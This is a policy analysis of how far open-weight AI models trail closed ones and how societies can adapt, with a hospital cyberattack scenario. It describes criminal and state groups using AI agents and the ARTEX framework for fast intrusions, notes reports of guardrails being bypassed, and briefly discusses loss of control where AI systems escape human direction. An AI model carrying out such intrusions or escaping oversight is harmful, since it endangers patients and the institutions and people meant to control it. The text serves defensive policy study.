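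A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best closed models, but that lag did not protect people still using the older version of Firefox. When an attack requires a fixed level of capability, the date an open model first reaches that level matters more than how far it trails the leading models.

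### Why the estimates differ

Developers' own tests tend to give shorter lags than independent ones. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and kept some questions private. In PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests.

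One likely reason is overfitting, which happens when a developer's training improves a model's results on familiar tests more than its ability to do other work. This can happen unintentionally, when copies of public test questions end up in the text that developers collect for training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench the model scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. A separate problem is that the maths tests leave little room for a lag to show, because GLM-5.2 and all four models that CAISI compared it with scored at least 95 per cent on each of them.

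A model's average score depends on how much weight each kind of test gets. Epoch's index ranks Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, slightly above Claude Opus 4, released that May. CAISI found K2 Thinking worse than Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering but much better on a maths test based on olympiad questions, where it scored 84 per cent against 67. Neither ranking is wrong, but the overall index is a poor guide to which of the two is better at programming.

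Benchmarks also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each one belongs to a particular era, so researchers should not use one fixed set to compare models over many years. The paper adds that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and K3 was 95 days behind, a difference that barely reflects this change in usefulness.

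Hosting can also distort the results, because a company that runs an open model with the wrong settings may make it look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce the developers' published scores. It could not do the same with K3, whose weights were not yet public. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

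Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated these models. An attacker with months to work on a model could adjust the prompts, build better software around it or train it further.

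The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This is the right way to find out how far behind Chinese developers are. But the public version of a closed model blocks many of a criminal's requests, so the best open model may already be more useful to him.

The delay is longer for people who want to run a model on their own hardware. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Developers partly catch up by building bigger models, which cost more to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs $0.94 per task, close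 to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about three times the cost of GLM-5.2.

The most reasonable summary for 2026 is a lag of three to four months in general capability and four to seven months in hacking. The general figure may be too short, because many of the tests it is based on are public and developers can train for them. CAISI found a lag of eight months for V4 Pro, which suggests how large the error could be.

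### From lag to caused delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If foreign developers had kept to their plans, a ban on publishing Fable 5.1's weights could therefore have added at most 64 days of delay after the model's launch. It would probably have added none, because Anthropic keeps its best weights closed anyway.

Such choices by the leading American companies mainly cause the delay, and its length depends on the followers. Shortages of chips and experienced researchers lengthen it, while distillation shortens it. The gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights adds a little more, 11 days for K3 and three for GLM-5.2.

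These causes also affect one another. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by distilling, so a chip control might add four months to the lag where distillation is difficult but only one month where it is easy. The total lag therefore can't simply be split into weeks caused by chips and weeks caused by skill.

None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of a legal limit, because they compare models rather than similar developers with and without a rule. Unnamed sources reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot in late 2026, but these don't isolate the effect of the new chip rule either, because American companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time.

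Researchers could better estimate the effect of the November 2026 chip rule by comparing Moonshot and Alibaba with other Chinese developers, which reportedly depend less on rented Nvidia chips abroad. Suppose Moonshot and Alibaba's average lag grows from two months to five after the rule, while the other developers' lag grows from four months to five. The difference between a three-month increase and a one-month increase would suggest that the rule added about two months to Moonshot and Alibaba's lag. Researchers would need several releases from each group, and they would have to allow for the defences against distillation, which may have hurt Moonshot more than others.

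The effect of those defences is harder to measure. One approach would be to compare skills that American filters block, such as advanced hacking, with ordinary coding, which they allow. If developers that distil heavily fall behind in coding but not in hacking after the defences tighten, the defences are probably the cause. But the results for K3 and GLM-5.2 already conflict, so two models are too few to tell.

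China's draft export controls could provide the clearest test of how much a limit on publication delays the release of weights. They would require an automatic licence to publish the weights of models above certain thresholds, but not those of smaller models. Researchers could measure the days between each model's launch and the publication of its weights. If the average rose from 10 days to 25 for large models after the rule took effect, but from three to five for small ones, the rule would have added about 13 days. This comparison would not capture cases where a developer responded by keeping its best model closed or by building a smaller one to stay under the thresholds.

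### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

Because most of the best open models come from China, a Chinese decision to stop publishing them would lengthen the lag more than any American limit on weights. The size of the increase would depend on who else publishes. Existing Chinese weights would remain available, so people would have to wait only for new capabilities.

Losing the supply of Chinese open models in May 2026 would have added roughly ten months to the lag behind closed models. The strongest American open model with a score in Epoch's data was apparently OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8. (Google's newer Gemma 4 had no score.) OpenAI's closed o3-mini had passed that level in January 2025, so American open models were at least 16 months behind. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was about six months behind.

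On 1 December 2026, Amazon published Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download, modify and use commercially under an acceptable-use policy. Ergo scores 323 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka calculates that on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro. By this measure, losing access to Chinese open-weight models would now add a little under three months to the delay.

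The dates below, which follow from Raschka's figures, show when the public would have received each level of ability without the Chinese models. They give another estimate of the loss from a Chinese halt.

| Level of general ability | First closed model | Chinese open weights | American open weights | Extra wait without the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23 April | 27 July | 1 December (Ergo) | About four months |
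| Ergo | 9 June | 4 November at the latest (K3.1 Pro) | 1 December | Four weeks or more |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 4 November | None by 3 December | Four weeks so far |

The four-month figure for K3's level would be lower if another American open model had reached that level before Ergo. Together, the two methods suggest that a Chinese halt in late 2026 would have delayed new general capabilities by one to four months. The delay for hacking could be quite different, since Ergo's abilities might be as uneven as K3's.

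Amazon's own results are more favorable to Ergo. Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, on Amazon's internal software engineering test. If that test were a good guide, losing K3.1 Pro would have set programmers back less than a month. But DeepSeek's self-reported results made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI found, so Amazon's claim needs independent testing.

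France is the other obvious source. Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Raschka lists its score as 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. That index uses a different scale from the Progress Index, so the score can't be compared with Ergo's 323 or converted into a delay in days. The category scores suggest that Large 4 would be a better substitute for a Chinese model in office work than in scientific work.

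Other countries are a less reliable backup, because Rakuten's model in Japan and Singapore's main national model both build on Chinese weights. If China stopped publishing weights, their developers could keep improving the versions they already have but would no longer receive a stronger base every few months.

The American estimate also depends on whether and when Amazon publishes its next open-weight model. If Amazon published nothing new for six months and nobody else outside China passed Ergo, the lag would grow from 177 days to about a year. Amazon might publish sooner if it saw a chance to win Moonshot's users, or it might keep its next model closed if it thought that would make more money without Chinese competition.

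As long as Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro, an American ban on Ergo would not lower the level of general ability available to the public. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing models, a ban on Ergo's successors would leave people waiting for Mistral or for a developer that has not yet published a competitive model.

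## Whether domestic adaptation can serve as the fallback

A release limit stops delaying access once somebody publishes weights that match the closed models. From then on, a country can only try to reduce the harm people do with the capability, so adaptation looks like the default fallback. A fallback is what remains when other options fail, such as the generator a hospital starts in a power cut. A default is what happens if nobody decides anything, such as staff working in the dark because the hospital never bought a generator.

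Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to happen by default, but think that adapting enough will require deliberate action and considerable investment. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a member of the same group, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped, but the decline came after decades of deaths.

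Adaptation has to reduce harm, so a society that only absorbs the damage has not adapted. Improvised measures can reduce harm but cause serious disruption. On 21 October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Taking a site down prevents attackers from breaking in through it but also cuts off the residents who use it.

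### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The attacks in 14 countries that the security firm CrowdStrike reported in October were espionage, although Ding and Anderson described the attackers only as hackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. Its AI agents ran mostly on DeepSeek's model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

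CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations, while Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports 140 compromised targets. Even nine is serious for 11 days' work, but the attack is weak evidence about the effect of open weights, because a state-backed group could probably have found a capable model even if DeepSeek had published nothing.

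A separate CrowdStrike report, published on 21 October, covers four smaller campaigns between May and August. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that they almost always chose older versions and relied on common security problems that the victims could have prevented. Vapor Panda also benefited from neglect when it got into a Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 file. Apparently, nobody had changed the keys since.

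Closed models help attackers too. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, August 2026) described a Cisco Talos study of records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Those hackers used mostly closed models. A country would therefore need to adapt even if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

Vapor Panda's agents ran on ARTEX, a free program that gives a model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. It works with models from several companies. Google has seen extortion gangs use it since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The developer withdrew the program in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, so, like open weights, it can't be recalled. A Google researcher said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge.

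The number of capable attackers will probably grow. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within 12 months. Two of the four groups broke into numerous organisations with fairly simple software, and CrowdStrike concluded that the main constraint on such campaigns is the attackers' budget for model use. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost roughly $1,200 with Claude Opus and $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the prices the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in July.

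### Three stages of an attack on a hospital

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes people less likely to use AI harmfully, either by denying them something else they need or by making them fear punishment. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

One of the four groups attacked at least 15 health organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one, according to *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, kv.by's Russian-language summary of CrowdStrike's report. That group used Claude, but a gang with an open-weight model could try the same thing. Suppose such a gang wants to steal a medium-sized hospital's patient records, lock the hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

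The times below are rough estimates for a hospital with ordinary security. A poorer or less organised one would need longer.

| Stage | Measure | Who acts | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Take staff contact details and unused login pages off the public internet | The hospital's IT staff | Days to weeks |
| Avoid | Find, charge and extradite the gang | Police, prosecutors and foreign governments | Years, if ever |
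| Defend | Change old passwords and keys | IT staff | Days |
| Defend | Require a second proof of identity at login | IT staff and everyone who logs in | One to three months |
| Defend | Repair the software in scanners and pumps | Manufacturers, then IT staff | Weeks to months |
| Defend | Separate medical devices from office computers | Managers, IT staff and contractors | One to two years |
| Defend | Replace machines that their makers no longer support | Whoever funds the hospital | Five to ten years |
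| Remedy | Keep offline backups and practise restoring them | IT staff | One to three months |
| Remedy | Practise working on paper and diverting ambulances | Doctors, nurses and neighbouring hospitals | Two to six months |
| Remedy | Sign a contract with a firm that responds to break-ins | Managers | Weeks, if a firm has room |
| Remedy | Compensate patients whose records leaked | Insurers, courts or the government | Months to years |

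The hospital can do little about avoidance by itself. It can make its staff harder to find and trick, but the threat of punishment depends on police and on whether the gang's home country cooperates. Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists, but these would take years to negotiate and would not bind governments that refuse to sign.

Defence has to be in place before the attack because AI agents work quickly. Microsoft described cases in which a group using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Help Net Security also describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the final spread through the network and theft of data took less than an hour, although the attackers had broken in by hand and then done nothing for two weeks. A hospital that checked its login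 records weekly might have caught such attackers during the pause, but not during the last hour.

Software that monitors the network continuously could help with that hour. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes models trained on a system's normal activity, which would flag unusual behaviour and start containing it before a person noticed. But such a model would need access to sensitive data and sit deep inside the hospital's systems, so Nouri wants strict security checks on it. A false alarm that disconnected a ward's equipment could hurt patients.

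If the gang gets through anyway, good backups and practised paper procedures let doctors keep treating people while technicians rebuild the computers. These measures don't help patients whose records the gang has already copied. Paying a ransom might shorten the disruption, but it would also help pay for the next attack.

The hospital will probably also need outside specialists, who were in short supply in October. In a Reuters survey carried by The Business Times, most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms reported sharp increases in break-ins that month, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 per cent. On 29 October alone, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away from January to June. The firms sell protection against such attacks and may have reason to exaggerate, though a company has little reason to invent customers it turned away. They also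 compared October with different periods, and their figures do not show how much of the increase AI caused.

A contract signed in advance helps a hospital get help sooner after a cyberattack. Google's Mandiant said that response firms were serving customers with existing contracts first and turning down most others, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. But if every hospital in a country signs a contract and the number of response specialists stays the same, some hospitals will still wait. Training more specialists takes years, so the government would have to start well before it needed them.

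About half of the measures in the table could be finished in the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones in hacking. Separating the network and replacing old machines would take longer, so hospitals have to start that work before anyone has built the model that makes it urgent.

### The case for resilience and its record

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, helps wherever a threat comes from. Resilience spreads defences across society, whereas nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. When worms spread through computer networks and caused billions of dollars in damage, people responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and getting better at installing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers.

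The October reports support this argument. Some attackers used Claude and others used DeepSeek, but they exploited the same kinds of neglected weaknesses. The Greek government body could have stopped its intruders by changing its keys, whichever model they used. A limit on one company's newest model would have helped much less, since most of the criminals were using old models.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs anyone can download have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained a lot from these programs, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. This comparison is less reassuring for a hospital, which buys most of its software and often cannot inspect or repair the code. An AI agent can also go beyond finding flaws and carry out most of an intrusion.

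Kapoor and Narayanan recall that during the earlier transition, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they accept that government action might have reduced the harm. They expect the transition to AI to be rough too unless governments invest in defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the "underwhelming" American record both to the need for new laws and money and to years of added procedure, which have given many of the people involved a way to block or delay the work. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company, which makes restriction tempting even when it achieves less. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. On coordination against cyberattacks, they could cite only a letter of recommendations from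 members of Congress.

Other evidence that adaptation is under way is modest. Digital Health Insights reported that the American health sector's coordinating council was preparing guidance on AI security for 2026, including instructions for responding to incidents. Such guidance is useful to hospitals that have the staff to follow it. Nouri thinks small utilities, schools and local governments also need tested tools and public help to install them. He cites a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which showed that AI systems could find and repair software flaws automatically. Somebody would still have to adapt such a tool to a small town's water system and maintain it.

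The clearest evidence of a shortfall is that firms turned victims away in October, but this shows a shortfall only in the capacity to respond after a break-in. It cannot show how much governments had spent on prevention or how many attacks that spending had stopped. Stopped attacks are hard to count this way because targets rarely call firms such as Sygnia about attacks that fail early.

### How much adaptation depends on delay

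Some adaptation helps whether or not anyone restricts AI models. For example, a hospital can make itself safer today by changing its old passwords.

Other measures work much better if defenders get a new model first. Suppose a company that makes hospital records software needs five months to use the model to find flaws in it, repair them and get hospitals to install the fixes. A six-month head start is enough, but if the developer publishes the weights on the first day, attackers get the model at the same time and some hospitals are exposed for up to five months. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages and giving defenders access to systems that can fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this.

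How much warning a country gets also depends on how long it has before a model spreads. Bernardi and colleagues list several sources of information about a coming risk. Before a model exists, governments can learn something from reports of large training runs. Before release, testers can measure what the model does. After release, the developer of a closed model can report how people use it, and anyone can report harm.

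Open weights weaken this system because nobody can observe what people do with their own copies. Governments then have to rely more on tests and on reports from victims, who have already been harmed by the time they report. Such warnings can also be slow. For example, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, in fields including health care, but the FBI did not issue its warning until November, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026).

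So adaptation to new capabilities depends on delay. The leading American developers already create that delay by keeping their best weights closed, so it doesn't have to come from a law. If one of them began publishing the weights of its best model at launch, defenders would have to rely on forecasts for any time to prepare.

A delay of a few months helps little with the slowest measures. A hospital that has to replace its scanners needs a credible forecast and a budget, and it would be wise to buy machines whose makers promise to keep repairing the software.

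A restriction can also delay adaptation, because people who trust it may put off preparing. Suppose a hospital board has $2 million to spend on either a new ward or a safer network. If officials say that access to the most dangerous model is restricted, the board will probably build the ward. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo such a restriction. A government could reduce this risk by announcing any limit together with the date it expects the limit to stop working and the work it wants finished by then.

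Bernardi and colleagues worry that developers will treat society's defences as permission to release risky models. A developer that says hospitals should protect themselves is asking other people to deal with the consequences of its release, and they may not be able to.

### Adapting with other countries' help

Argentina has no frontier developer to restrict, so it cannot delay a capability by limiting its own companies. For countries in this position, adaptation is the main option from the start, and how much warning they get depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments and a few companies.

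Countries do not have to do all the work of adaptation at home. When someone repairs PHP or a widely used browser, every country that uses it can install the fix. Shared reporting of flaws is therefore valuable to a small country, which could never search so much software itself. But the fix does nothing until somebody in that country installs it, and foreign aid rarely pays for the IT staff who would do this at places like rural hospitals.

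Incident reports can also protect people elsewhere. Google has traced the use of ARTEX by several groups back to late August. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which used the same program, began about a month later. A warning shared in early September, with signs for defenders to look for, might have reached those institutions in time, but investigators may not have recognised the program for what it was by then.

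International cooperation matters even more for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Toner recommends screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Nouri describes how AI might compare each requested sequence with a database of fragments from dangerous pathogens and halt production if it finds a match. Screening is a form of avoidance because it denies an attacker a material he needs. If suppliers in one country screen and those in another do not, he can order from the second. A country therefore gets only part of the benefit from its own rules unless other governments adopt similar ones.

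### Where adaptation may fail

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she thinks it may be extremely difficult to change how critical infrastructure operators handle security. Her worry about several new threats arriving together is reasonable, partly because responding to different threats can require the same people. In October, a bank and a hospital attacked on the same day might both have called Mandiant. If a new biological threat had emerged that week, the hospital's managers would have had to deal with it while their computers were down.

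The speed of adaptation matters most when damage is permanent. Bernardi and colleagues worry about harms that become irreversible if left unchecked for even a short time. A society can recover from a month of fraud, but it cannot undo deaths from an attack.

Biology could be the hardest case for adaptation if Amodei is right that an attack could be quick and the defence would take years. Even his best-case example of defence, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, took a long time.

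Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at each of these points, for example by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders. Toner's proposals also weaken Amodei's comparison, because some defences can be prepared before an attack. Stockpiled masks work against a new virus, and research on broad vaccines can start now.

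The disagreement depends largely on how hard the practical steps of an attack remain. If a model can guide a novice through laboratory work and common suppliers sell everything needed, screening will catch fewer attackers and defence will depend much more on stockpiles and vaccines. If the tests that Amodei wants before release showed that attack was far easier than defence, keeping the model from spreading would be much more valuable than in cybersecurity, where a vendor can often fix a flaw within weeks.

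Toner does not apply her argument to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in other people's hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual version of the problem, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them better or more cheaply. Avoidance would mean restricting automation in high-stakes work until the systems had proved trustworthy. Defence would mean requiring a person to oversee important decisions, and remedy would mean removing a harmful system from its role. These measures could work while people still understand what the system is doing and can switch it off. But a hospital that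 had let an AI system run its admissions for ten years might be unable to switch it off, because nobody on the staff remembered how to do the work.
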